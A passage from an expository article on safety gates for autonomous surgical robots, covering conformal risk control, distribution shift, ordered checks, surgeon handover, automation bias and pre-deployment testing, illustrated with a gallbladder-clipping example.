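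Luo and colleagues argue that the average is good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, but less so for a company with a large fleet. A manufacturer of surgical robots is in the company's position. If it installs a threshold that is off by chance in every hospital, the error affects all the patients. In repeated random splits of driving data, Luo and colleagues found variances in the miss rate below 0.003 and considered these low. At a target of 4%, however, the variance was 0.0019, which is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points and so larger than the target itself. Small test sets account for some of that variation.

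#### Using human labels

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, reduce the need for real failures by having a person watch recorded or simulated runs and stop each one when it looks unsafe. The system stores the robot's state at that moment and later raises an alarm when a new state is close enough to a stored one. Comparing this distance with the distance to known safe states reduced false alarms. In simulation, a drone crashed in 52% of its original runs. With the warning system, calibrated on 25 unsafe runs for a target miss rate of 20%, it had no collisions in 50 test runs.

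Repeated checks don't weaken this guarantee. Each unsafe run supplies one stored state, and a run with no alarm at any time also had none at the moment it became unsafe. Extra checks can only improve the chance of catching a failure, though they also add false alarms.

For the gallbladder robot, surgeons could watch recorded proposals and mark the clips they would refuse to place. This would yield far more cases than waiting for injuries. The resulting threshold would limit how often the gate passes a clip that surgeons would refuse, but the gate would still pass a clip on a variant duct that looks ordinary to them on video.

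Feldman and colleagues also show how to choose the target miss rate ε. If a share β of runs becomes unsafe, the share that becomes unsafe without a warning is at most ε × β. Suppose 1% of clips would injure a patient and the team wants no more than 0.1% of all clips to do so without a warning. Then ε can be 10%, which requires nine recorded injuries, or an archive of about 900 clips at that injury rate.

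### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction limits how often an event happens. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends it to limit the average of a loss, which can be any bounded measure of harm that never rises as the system becomes more cautious.

For the gate, let L_i(t) = 1 if clip i caused an injury and a gate with threshold t would have let it through, and 0 otherwise. To keep the average loss at or below α, the team picks the least cautious threshold for which

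[L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + L_n(t) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next patient as if the worst had happened, since nobody knows that outcome yet. If α is 0.1% and no recorded injury got past the gate, the condition becomes

1 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.001, so n ≥ 999.

With 998 clips, the method falls back on its most cautious setting, which stops every proposal, even if no injury in the archive would have passed. If one would have passed, the team needs 1,999 clips. These clip counts are enough to bound an average, in the sense described above. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk itself is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 uneventful cases.

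A large archive can also require a very low threshold. At an injury rate of 0.5%, 999 clips include about five injuries, and the gate has to stop all five. If the model gave one of them a risk estimate of 0.3%, the gate must stop every clip with an estimate at least that high. In the running example, patients with the variant duct have the same 0.68% estimate as everyone else with similar video, so one injury among them would force the gate to stop every clip with similar video.

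On medical images, the method performs as the theory predicts. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to limit the share of each gut polyp that a network's outline missed. With 1,000 images for calibration, 781 for testing and a target of 10%, the average share missed over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Random splitting made the calibration and test images exchangeable, so the experiment doesn't test what happens at a new hospital. In surgery, *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal methods to forecasts of where an instrument will move in endoscopic video, which is a different task from deciding whether to stop.

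Conformal risk control can't be applied directly to the expected cost at the start of this section, because a stricter gate reduces missed failures but increases needless interruptions, so the total can rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses like this the method can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof of the method's guarantee depends on stability, roughly that removing one calibration case shouldn't change the result much, which makes guarantees possible for some other losses. It is simpler to bound missed injuries alone and report the interruptions separately. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) makes the standard rule less cautious, but it also assumes exchangeable cases.

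### When the next patient isn't like the calibration cases

Robots and surgeons select clips differently, so their clips aren't exchangeable, and a threshold calibrated on surgeons' clips has no guarantee for clips proposed by a robot. A new hospital or camera also breaks exchangeability.

At the referral centre described earlier, the video looks the same, but the injury rate for these clips is 2.08% instead of 0.68%. A threshold that kept the average loss below 1% at the first hospital could allow up to 2.4% at the centre, the original limit plus the 1.4-point difference in injury rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a general bound of this kind, based on the distance between the two distributions. To use it, the centre would have to know that distance, which here it could learn only from its own patients' injuries.

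Luo and colleagues calibrate their method only on failures, so its miss rate still holds if failures become more or less common, as long as the failures themselves look the same. They confirmed this by deleting safe examples from their driving data. The share of flags that are correct would still change with the failure rate.

For a change in case mix, there are weighted versions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each calibration case the weight

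w(x) = frequency of x at the new hospital / frequency of x at the old one.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same weights for risk control. For a new patient x, the threshold has to satisfy

[w(x₁)L₁(t) + … + w(x_n)L_n(t) + w(x)] / [w(x₁) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)] ≤ α.

In the earlier example, half of the old hospital's patients had severe inflammation, compared with nine in ten at the new one. Severe cases therefore get a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and mild ones 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. With a 0.1% target and no observed loss, the gate now needs about 1,800 calibration cases before it can pass anything for a severe patient, and about 200 for a mild one. For a kind of patient the old hospital rarely treated, the weight becomes very large and the gate correctly stops everything.

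Weighting also makes the results less reliable. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this as a reduction in effective sample size, which is commonly approximated as (Σw)² / Σw². In this example, 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of about 610.

The hospital rarely knows the weights, but it can estimate them without waiting for outcomes by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' cases apart. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the effect of estimated weights on risk control to future research. A classifier would also find no difference at the referral centre, because the videos look identical, so every weight would be 1 and the threshold would not change.

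The referral centre would have to set its threshold using data from its own patients. If it removes 500 gallbladders a year and counts one clip from each operation, it would need two years to collect 999 clips with known outcomes. If it changed cameras partway through, it might have to start the count again.

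## What the system does when a check fails

A threshold determines when the gate stops a proposal but not what the robot should do next. A robot that stops partway through a task may be holding a needle or pressing on a bleeding vessel, and the surgeon may not be ready to take over.

### Four checks in order

The gate needs to run its checks in a fixed order, because each check is meaningful only if the proposal has passed the earlier ones.

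| Step | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved use | Do the patient, procedure, equipment and software match the approved list? | An update has changed the labelling network |
| 2. Familiarity | Do the scene and the proposed action resemble the training cases? | Blood covers the lens |
| 3. Uncertainty | Do the risk models agree closely enough? | One model of five puts the risk at 4.4% |
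| 4. Risk | Is the estimate below the limit? | The estimate is 1.3% and the limit is 1% |

The proposal goes ahead only if it passes all four steps. A check that crashes or returns nothing counts as a failure. The first step needs hardly any computing, so the system can run it before the operation and again whenever someone changes an instrument. The other three have to run again just before the clip closes, because the scene may have changed since the surgeon approved the proposal.

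A low risk estimate must never cancel a flag from an earlier step. Write f for the estimate, q for the chance that it doesn't apply to this scene, and r for the risk when it doesn't:

actual risk = (1 − q) × f + q × r.

If q is 20% and r is 6%, the second term alone is 1.2%, so the clip exceeds a 1% limit even if the model estimates a risk of zero. Nobody knows q or r for a really new scene, but relying on f alone amounts to assuming that q is zero.

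Ignoring OOD flags whenever the risk estimate is below 0.1% would reduce interruptions, but it could allow tasks whose estimates are low only because the model is extrapolating beyond its training data. In the earlier ReLU network example, an unusual measurement lowered the estimate from 0.68% to 0.034%, so this rule would allow the clip. Averaging the raw outputs of the detector and the risk model can fail in the same way, because a very low risk output offsets a high novelty score.

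If a proposal fails at step 1 or 2, the screen should show the reason and leave out the risk estimate. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability with two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify. A surgeon who reads "unfamiliar duct junction" beside "0.68%" may well remember the number better than the reason for the failure.

### The variant duct, detected and missed

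Suppose a patient at the referral centre has a cystic duct with the variant junction. In one version of the operation, the surgeon takes an X-ray with contrast dye before placing any clip, and someone enters the result in the system. In the other, the surgeon takes no X-ray.

| Step | With the X-ray | Without the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Fails: the list covers only the usual junction | Passes: the record doesn't mention the junction |
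| Familiarity | Not run | Passes: thousands of past clips look the same |
| Uncertainty | Not run | Passes: all five models return about 0.68% |
| Risk | Not run | Passes: 0.68% is below 1% |
| Result | The gate withholds the clip | The clip closes, with a true risk of 6% |

The risk model would have returned 0.68% in both versions, because the X-ray isn't one of its inputs. The extra measurement helps only because the gate checks it before it uses the estimate.

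Suppose the X-ray finds 90% of the variants. Of 1,000 patients at the centre, 300 have the variant, so the gate stops 270 clips and releases 730. The expected number of injuries among the released clips is

30 × 6% + 700 × 0.4% = 4.6,

compared with about 21 when nobody takes an X-ray. But if the surgeons looked at the 270 stopped clips and approved every one at the same point, about 16 of those patients would be injured, and nearly all the benefit would be gone.

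### A patented design for handing over control

*Surgical Robot Evolution and Handoff* (Roh, Esterberg and colleagues, 2022), US patent 11,389,248, describes a gate of this general kind. The patent belongs to IX Innovation. It is not evidence that the design works, and its thresholds are examples.

In the patent, a "surgery module" trained on past operations picks the next action, such as widening an incision to 1.5 inches to reach the spine. A "safety module" then gives the action a confidence score and compares it with a threshold. In the main example, the score is 94% and the threshold is 97%, so the system prompts the surgeon with a sound, a light or a vibration, and the surgeon takes control. The patent also suggests thresholds of 0.7 and 90% elsewhere. If the score is high enough, the system shows the surgeon what it is about to do, for example with an animation of a screw entering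 a vertebra. The surgeon can let it continue, delay it to look more closely, or take over.

Roh and colleagues intend a low score to indicate insufficient training data, for example when a procedure is new or a patient isn't similar enough to earlier ones. In the patent's first claim, the robot does not perform the planned step, the surgeon completes it by hand, and the robot then continues with the following steps by itself. In other claims, the surgeon can override a low score and tell the robot to proceed.

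The patent relies on a single score for the first three steps above, but that score doesn't estimate harm. In the detailed example, it indicates whether this surgeon would take the same action next. The software learns this by predicting surgeons' actions and checking the predictions against what the surgeons did. Even if the score were perfectly calibrated, a robot that took 50 independent actions at 97% confidence would have a 78% chance of taking at least one that the surgeon would not have chosen. Some of those actions would be harmless, and the score doesn't distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

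One version of the design also disables the surgeon's controls while the robot works autonomously, until the surgeon asks for control and the robot can safely stop the current step. This delay makes sense when a needle is halfway through tissue. However, if the software has mislabelled a duct, it may also be wrong about when it can safely stop, and the surgeon would be locked out while the clip closed. A surgical robot therefore needs a stop control that the software cannot block.

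### Asking a model to judge itself

When a confidence score comes from the model that chose the action, the same mistake can affect both the choice and the score. If the system takes the common bile duct for the cystic duct, clipping it looks like what a surgeon would do next, and the confidence is high. Sinha and colleagues note that confidence measures are also hard to keep calibrated on unfamiliar data.

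A second model doesn't solve this if it receives the same labels. Sinha and colleagues suggest using sensors beyond the model's own inputs. In the gallbladder example, these could be the X-ray or a force sensor. Low confidence from the model is still a useful extra reason to block a proposal, but every proposal should have to pass the other checks, however confident the model is.

### Choosing a safe response

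Prompting the surgeon is one possible response to a failed check, and the right response depends on what the instruments are doing.

| Response | When it helps | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the proposal | The robot hasn't started the task | The patient may need the task done quickly |
| Gather another view | Smoke or an instrument hides the duct | Repeated attempts can let a bad proposal through |
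| Propose a smaller step | A reversible step would reveal more anatomy | Many small risks add up |
| Hold still | The instrument and tissue are stable | Tissue moves against the instrument, or bleeding continues |
| Withdraw | The jaws are empty and the way out is clear | A needle or gripped tissue may tear |
| Hand over | The surgeon is watching and has time | The surgeon may act before understanding the scene |

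Another view can settle a doubt about a hidden duct, but the gate shouldn't allow repeated attempts until one view passes. If each new view had an independent 20% chance of letting a bad clip through, the chance of it getting through in five attempts would be 67%. A safer rule allows one or two more views and requires the new image to show what caused the flag to be raised, for example that smoke was blocking the view and has now cleared. Moving the camera is also a task and carries a small risk of touching something.

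A smaller step might be to expose another centimetre of duct before proposing the clip again. The gate has to check this step as a new proposal. It also needs a limit on the total risk of the sequence, because ten steps with an independent 1% risk each have a combined risk of 9.6%. Without that limit, a dangerous task could pass the gate if the planner split it into small enough steps.

Stopping can be dangerous. If an artery is bleeding and the robot proposes to clip it, withholding the clip lets the bleeding continue while the surgeon works out what is wrong. If the robot is already pressing on the artery, it should keep pressing, because withdrawing would be the worst choice. A curved needle in tissue has to come out along its own curve, since a straight pull can tear the wound. Holding the needle rigidly can also tear tissue that moves as the patient breathes. The robot in Thompson and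 colleagues' trial could wait for help without causing harm because it worked on chicken and beef, which did not bleed or move with breathing.

For these reasons, the designer should choose a response for every stage of a task before the robot begins it. The robot can hold still or back away while the clip applier is near the duct with its jaws open. No response in the table can undo a locked clip, so the last check has to finish before the jaws start to close. The response also can't depend on whatever has just failed. For example, if the robot stopped because its camera picture froze, it can't use that picture to find a clear way out.

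### A suturing robot that flags unfamiliar scenes

Empleo and colleagues combined an uncertainty check with a limit on the robot's movement, so that the limit could still protect the tissue if the check failed. They worked entirely in a simulator with da Vinci instrument arms, a camera and a synthetic suturing pad. The robot started with the needle in its gripper and had to bring the tip to the entry point and insert it.

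The team used a program with access to the exact positions of the needle and the entry point to generate about 100 demonstrations for training and 33 for validation. They then trained an ensemble of *diffusion policies*. A diffusion policy starts with a random sequence of movements and removes the randomness in stages (100 here) until the sequence is usable. Each stage uses the camera image and the arm's position. Each network predicted eight steps ahead, and the robot carried out four steps of the ensemble's average prediction before the networks predicted again.

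To measure disagreement, the team took the largest absolute value in the covariance matrix of the predicted movements. They first recorded this value in familiar runs, to which they fitted a normal distribution. A *likelihood-ratio test* then compared how well that distribution explained each new value with how well an alternative could. In the simplest version, the alternative has the same spread but can take any mean, and the ratio is

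λ = e^(−z²/2),

where z is the distance of the new value from the familiar mean, in standard deviations. At the 5% significance level, which the study used, this version raises a flag when z is beyond about 1.96 in either direction. Empleo and colleagues also scaled the familiar spread by a factor. A larger factor gives fewer false alarms but makes the test slower to react.

| Change to the scene | Runs | Result |
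|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped at step 8 | 12 | Flagged at step 30 |
| Camera moved to a poor angle | 8 | Flagged throughout the runs |
| Pad moved during the approach | 9 | Often not flagged, and the robot corrected its path |
| Pad moved after the needle went in | 27 | Flagged at around step 70 |

For 22 steps after the needle dropped, the robot kept suturing without it and the detector raised no flag. Empleo and colleagues think the image changed too little because the pad or the arm mostly hid the needle. Detection might take even longer with a single robot, since the team tested the highest disagreement among the 12 runs at each step. A sensor in the gripper could probably detect an empty jaw much sooner.

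The detector often didn't flag the moved pad because the new position looked like one of the starting positions in training. That is a good result, since the robot could handle the new position. The camera result is harder to interpret because Empleo and colleagues deliberately chose poor angles, so the trial doesn't show how the detector would respond to ordinary camera movement. Surgeons move the camera all the time, and a detector that flags every new angle would interrupt them constantly.

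The system displayed these flags but did not act on them. The robot kept going so that the researchers could watch its behaviour, and the study therefore did not test a handover. The team graphed the detections but did not report miss or false-alarm rates.

The networks may also disagree when the demonstrations show more than one safe route, for example if half pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Empleo and colleagues discuss this as a problem for calibrating the detector. It could also affect the movement itself, because the average of a left path and a right path may lead straight into the obstacle.

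### Barriers that limit the robot's movement

The second layer of protection in the study is a *control barrier function*, which limits how fast an instrument can approach the edge of a permitted region. Empleo and colleagues used an ellipsoid around the suturing area. With D for the instrument's displacement from the centre along each axis, and a, b and c for the ellipsoid's half-lengths,

h = 1 − (D_x²/a² + D_y²/b² + D_z²/c²).

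The value of h is 1 at the centre, 0 on the boundary and negative outside. If v is the velocity that the policy asks for and n is a unit vector pointing inward, the filter sends the robot

v_safe = v + max(−n·v − αh, 0) × n,

where α sets how cautious the filter is. The instrument can move outward at a speed of up to αh. If the policy asks for more, the filter removes the excess and leaves the rest of the movement alone.

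Suppose the region is a sphere with a radius of 10 mm and α is 10 mm per second. At 8 mm from the centre, h is 0.36, so the filter reduces a requested outward speed of 6 mm per second to 3.6 mm per second. At 9.5 mm the limit is about 1 mm per second, and at the boundary it is zero. The limit doesn't depend on why the policy produced the request, so the filter works even when every uncertainty check has missed the problem.

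Empleo and colleagues tested the filter offline by recording the path of the needle tip in the simulator and then calculating what the filter would have done. The original path left the ellipsoid, but the filtered path stayed inside it. They couldn't run the filter live because the simulator allowed at most one correction per second. At 6 mm per second, the instrument would cross the last 2 mm of the example region long before the next correction. They don't expect this to be a problem on a real robot, because the research version of the da Vinci accepts at least 100 commands per second.

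The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the robot follows the corrected velocity quickly and that outside disturbances stay within a known limit. The da Vinci's cables can slacken, and its position sensors are at the motor end, so the tip may not be where the software calculates it to be. If that error can reach 2 mm, the designer should shrink the 10 mm sphere to 8 mm.

The filter can only enforce the boundary it is given. Empleo and colleagues placed the boundary by hand in a simulated scene. They suggest that surgeons could draw it before the operation or on a screen during it, and that software could keep it aligned with the patient. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) summarises a similar proposal from Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University, who wants patient-specific models to keep robots within protective boundaries. Such a model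 would have to follow tissue that moves and changes shape as the surgeon cuts.

In the gallbladder example, a developer might set the filter to keep the clip applier at least 5 mm from the common bile duct. If the labelling network has swapped the two ducts, the filter will protect the cystic duct and leave the common bile duct exposed. A position barrier also doesn't stop the jaws from closing, so the applier can still clip the wrong duct if it lies inside the permitted region.

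### How quickly can a surgeon take over?

Researchers know much more about handover in cars than in surgery. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* found that studies of surgical automation rarely test handover. It also warns that a surgeon may become less aware of the scene while the robot works alone, and that an unexpected request to take over can itself be dangerous.

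Two terms from driving research help describe the handover from robot to surgeon. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines *takeover time* as the interval between the car's request for the driver to take over and the driver's first conscious input. The *time budget* is how long the driver has before the automation disengages. The car may slow down in the meantime, and a surgical robot would need a similar way to give the surgeon time to take over, such as holding a stable position.

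In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) attached a steering wheel to the controls of a da Vinci surgical robot's console and connected them to a driving simulator. Fifteen licensed drivers kept their heads out of the console and typed a text message while the car drove itself. After 40 to 60 seconds, an alarm sounded three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian, and the driver had to take over. In half of the scenarios, the alarm was false and the pedestrian was on the pavement.

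Average takeover time was 2.82 seconds in runs with a collision and 2.70 seconds in runs without one, so drivers typically used nearly all of the three seconds before they touched the controls. Takeover time did not correlate significantly with collisions. After each run, the researchers also used a questionnaire to score how well drivers understood the scene. In the last two of the four scenarios, drivers with higher scores had significantly fewer collisions, with correlations of about −0.60 and −0.55. Across all the runs, the relationship was weak and could have been due to chance.

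The false alarms did some harm, as collisions increased in the second scenario, where the alarm was false but a car was coming the other way. Most collisions in the experiment were with the kerb. There were 15 participants, and the scenarios came in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the differences. The times don't transfer directly to an operation, because the participants were drivers who had been looking at a phone. But a surgeon who returns to the console after looking away also has to understand the scene before moving anything.

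Warning people earlier seems to help, even if they then react more slowly. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes a driving study by Gold and colleagues in which a longer time budget led to slower reactions but better driving. In another study, giving an explanation with the request delayed the response. Participants in a third study preferred an explanation 30 seconds before the critical situation and the request 15 seconds before it. This suggests that a surgical robot should report a doubtful duct while the clip applier is still some way off. If the jaws take one second to close, a request that arrives when they start to move comes too late for the surgeon to respond.

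### When people accept a wrong answer

A surgeon with plenty of time may still approve a bad clip because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. The closest evidence from surgery concerns written advice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 difficult heart-surgery scenarios, then saw expert answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.57% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% the other way. Leon and colleagues concluded that the surgeons had too readily accepted plausible but incorrect reasoning. Nobody was operating at the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about how surgeons would respond to a robot's proposal during surgery. SAGES's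 *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* also warns that surgeons may defer to a system without enough scrutiny.

Stronger experiments come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

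| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The size of the effect may differ in practice because the researchers made up the suggestions, and 30% of those after the first ten were wrong, which is a high error rate for a medical product.

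Surgeons could mark the cystic duct themselves before they see the robot's proposal, but a radiography experiment suggests that this safeguard wouldn't be enough by itself. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). The gate should therefore treat a disagreement between the surgeon's mark and the robot's as a failed check, so that the surgeon can't resolve it just by accepting the robot's answer.

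Such errors also affect patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a false computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* points out that automation bias also includes failing to act because the system gave no warning. This makes the missed variant more dangerous. Without the gate, a surgeon might have felt uneasy about the duct and taken an X-ray, but after all four checks pass, the same surgeon may decide that the X-ray isn't necessary.

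### False alarms and falling attention

*Alarm fatigue* is the opposite problem, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding after many false alarms. Levendovics and colleagues included false alarms, but four alarms per driver are too few to measure alarm fatigue. A study of electronic prescribing, also cited in *Black Box Warning*, found that erroneous alerts increased the total number of prescribing errors. Wrong alerts can therefore cause harm, but the study doesn't show that people had become tired of them. It is uncertain how quickly surgeons would start to ignore a gate.

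The system can make its flags easier to take seriously by showing what failed, such as "clip applier not on approved list", so that the surgeon knows where to look. Handling some failures without an alarm can also help, for instance by waiting for smoke to clear before proposing the clip again.

If the gate rarely hands control to surgeons, they may also be unprepared to take over. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* warns that surgeons may lose skill as they rely on automation, which is especially risky if failures are infrequent, because they then have to take over a difficult task with little recent practice.

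Roh and colleagues' patent proposes retraining the software to keep surgeons' interventions below a chosen level, so that the robot performs, for example, at least 95% of its planned steps autonomously. But interventions could fall from 10% of steps to 2% either because the robot improved or because the surgeons stopped checking its proposals.

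## Testing the checks before use and monitoring them afterwards

Roh and colleagues aim in their patent for the number of interventions to fall, but a fall is an improvement only if the gate still stops the proposals it should. Before the robot treats a patient, a team can test this by giving the gate proposals for which the team already knows the right decision. Once hospitals use the robot, the team has to keep auditing the gate's decisions.

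### A test plan built from foreseeable changes

The plan starts with a list of what could differ between the training cases and a future operation. Most of it is foreseeable, because hospitals buy new cameras, manufacturers update software and some patients have unusual ducts. The team writes down beforehand what the gate should do in each case. It then sets some kinds of change aside and never uses them to train a detector or choose a threshold. An invented plan for the gallbladder robot might begin like this:

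| Area | Changes the team may tune on | Changes kept for the final test | Correct response in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Mild and severe inflammation | Variant duct junction | Withhold the clip |
| Equipment | Worn clip applier | New model of clip applier | Withhold the clip |
| Imaging | Smoke, blur, dim light | Frozen picture | Withhold the clip |
| Workflow | Steps in a different order | Assistant pulls the gallbladder from the other side | Ask for another view |
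| Harmless changes | Different gloves | Different drapes | Carry on |

The tuning and test data have to contain different kinds of change. If a team tunes on half of its smoky images and tests on the other half, it learns how well the gate handles smoke but nothing about frozen pictures. In Jungo and colleagues' eye-surgery study, the detector trained on four artificial corruptions did worse on the four it hadn't seen. A reserved kind of change also works only once. If the team adjusts a threshold after seeing the frozen-picture results, frozen pictures have become tuning data, and the next test needs a new kind of change. It helps if someone outside the development team keeps the reserved cases.

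The harmless changes test whether the gate stops even when a change doesn't matter. Combinations of changes are harder to cover. With five changes in each of four areas, there are 20 single changes but 150 pairs from different areas, so the team has to choose the likely pairs to test, such as a new camera and a new clip applier that arrive in the same delivery.

The gate will fail the test in the first row unless someone has taken an X-ray, because the variant looks ordinary on video. The test still belongs in the plan, because the manufacturer can then record the failure in the instructions for use and tell hospitals which measurement they have to add.

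### Testing people and software together

Testing the software alone can be misleading about how well the whole gate works, because the result also depends on how surgeons respond to the flags. Suppose 40 of 1,000 recorded proposals would clip the wrong duct. The software flags 30 of the 40, so its miss rate is 25%. But the surgeons in the test approve 6 of the 30 flagged clips anyway and stop only 2 of the 10 unflagged ones, so 14 of the 40 (35%) go ahead. If a similar group of surgeons without the gate had let only 12 through, the gate would have increased the number of wrong clips.

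The comparison group is therefore essential. The team should assign surgeons to the two groups at random and not tell them which proposals contain a planted error. It also has to consider how common the errors are, because at 4% surgeons soon learn to expect them and look harder than they would in a hospital where almost every proposal is fine. Some sessions should be long and uneventful, with one bad proposal near the end or none at all. The analysis has to account for the number of surgeons as well as the number of proposals, because 200 decisions by five surgeons give little evidence about how other surgeons would decide.

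### Harm among accepted proposals

The most useful result of such a test is a curve. Write s_i for the gate's score for proposal i, where a higher score means more doubt, and y_i = 1 if carrying out the proposal would cause the injury. At threshold t, the gate accepts every proposal with s_i ≤ t. Then

share accepted = (proposals with s_i ≤ t) / (all proposals)

accepted harm = (proposals with s_i ≤ t and y_i = 1) / (proposals with s_i ≤ t).

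The *accepted-harm curve* plots accepted harm against the share accepted, for every threshold from strict to lenient. Machine-learning researchers call it a risk–coverage curve.

Two detectors can have the same AUROC but differ clearly on this curve. In another invented test, 100 of 10,000 proposals would injure the patient. Detectors P and Q each sort the proposals into the 1,000 most doubtful, the next 4,000 and the remaining 5,000. P puts 55 of the dangerous proposals in the most doubtful group, 15 in the next and 30 in the last. Q puts 30, 54 and 16 in the same groups. Both have an AUROC of 0.705 for telling dangerous proposals from safe ones.

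| Share accepted | Accepted harm with P | Accepted harm with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 90% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 50% | 0.60% | 0.32% |

A hospital that can tolerate stopping one proposal in ten should choose P. If the limit on accepted harm is 0.4%, only Q can meet it, and the robot will then do half of its proposed tasks. P's AUROC doesn't reveal that tightening the check from 90% acceptance to 50% stops 4,000 more proposals but leaves the rest slightly more dangerous on average, because the additional proposals it stops are safer than those it still accepts.

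AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while a gate uses only one. It also stays the same when harm becomes more common, as long as the score distributions for dangerous and safe proposals don't change. But accepted harm roughly doubles when a rare harm becomes twice as common, so the team should draw the curve for the case mix it expects, with a separate curve for each reserved change. An AUROC for novelty is even less useful to a hospital, since many unfamiliar proposals are harmless.

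The curve leaves out patients whose proposals the gate refused. The delay may harm some of them, so a report should give the number harmed alongside the curve. The curve is also least precise where it matters most. Q's 0.32% is based on 16 injuries, and its 95% confidence interval, about 0.18% to 0.52%, includes the hospital's limit.

These tests concern only accidental changes and give no assurance against deliberate tampering. Tampering needs separate security testing because an attacker can search for an altered image or false instrument number that passes every check, even if it would rarely occur by chance.

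### Records, simulators, animal tissue and patients

The accepted-harm curve requires y_i, the result of carrying out each proposal, and only some of the four usual places to test a surgical robot can provide it.

| Setting | What a test can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded operations | How the checks respond to real patients' anatomy, smoke and bleeding | What a clip would have done if the surgeon didn't place it |
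| Simulation | How the system responds to rare or dangerous failures, many times over | Anything the simulator omits or gets wrong |
| Animal tissue | Whether camera, software and instruments work together on real tissue | Human anatomy, and injuries that appear days later |
| Supervised clinical use | How the system works with patients and a surgical team | Rare harms, and the results of clips the surgeon stopped |

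Replay needs few resources and should come early. A hospital can then run the gate during ordinary operations with its output hidden from the surgeon, which tests the gate with the current equipment at little risk to the patient. Experts can judge whether each proposed clip was on the right duct, which gives the rate of wrong proposals but not the rate of injuries.

Kernbach, Brat, Topol and colleagues propose a similar sequence for humanoid robots, according to Humanoid Guide's *Framework puts humanoid operating room robots in support roles*. They would test the robots in laboratories and simulators before any clinical use. They would then start with low-risk jobs such as stocking supplies, because evidence of safety and clinical benefit is still lacking.

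A simulator supplies y_i for every proposal, including the disastrous ones, but each value comes only from the simulator's own model. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* describes an earlier study in which Thananjeyan and colleagues used a tissue simulator to train software to tension and cut soft material. The software cut accurately, but differences between the simulator and reality occasionally led to entanglement and unwanted deformation in real runs. A team that tested a gate only in that simulator would not have tested it on either problem.

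### Digital replicas at Johns Hopkins

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University try to narrow this gap by building virtual replicas of actual operating rooms (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *TwinOR*). Someone films the empty room for about 20 minutes, and software takes 40 to 50 hours to turn the video into a three-dimensional model. Four pairs of cameras on the walls then record how staff and large equipment move during a procedure, and the system adds these movements to the model. Researchers can replay the scene from any position, such as that of a robot's camera.

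They built replicas from two mock operations in one room and a real patient's lung procedure in another. Surfaces were off by an average of 14 mm in the first room and 23 mm in the second. In the mock operations, people's joint positions were off by 3.5 cm, and large equipment was off by an average of 9 cm in tests. Given images from a virtual camera in the replica, a standard depth-estimation network had an average error of 7 mm, and its image-matching errors were close to those reported for real indoor scenes.

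The replica is accurate enough to test whether a nurse walking past blocks a robot's view of the table, but not to test a clip on a duct a few millimetres wide. It also doesn't model small instruments or soft tissue.

*Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, demonstrated the approach at a conference in November 2026. A humanoid robot had to clear an operating room after a procedure by picking up bottles and other objects the team had left behind. The researchers tried many variations in the replica, chose one version of the software, and ran it on a physical robot in a mock operating room. Unberath argued that tests of accuracy and repeatability are largely enough for a machine that follows a fixed plan, but that one that chooses its next move also needs tests across the anatomy,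 rooms and situations it may encounter.

When developers choose the version with the best simulated score, that score will probably overstate its performance because of the optimizer's curse. The physical test should therefore include conditions that played no part in the choice.

### SRT-H and eight gallbladders

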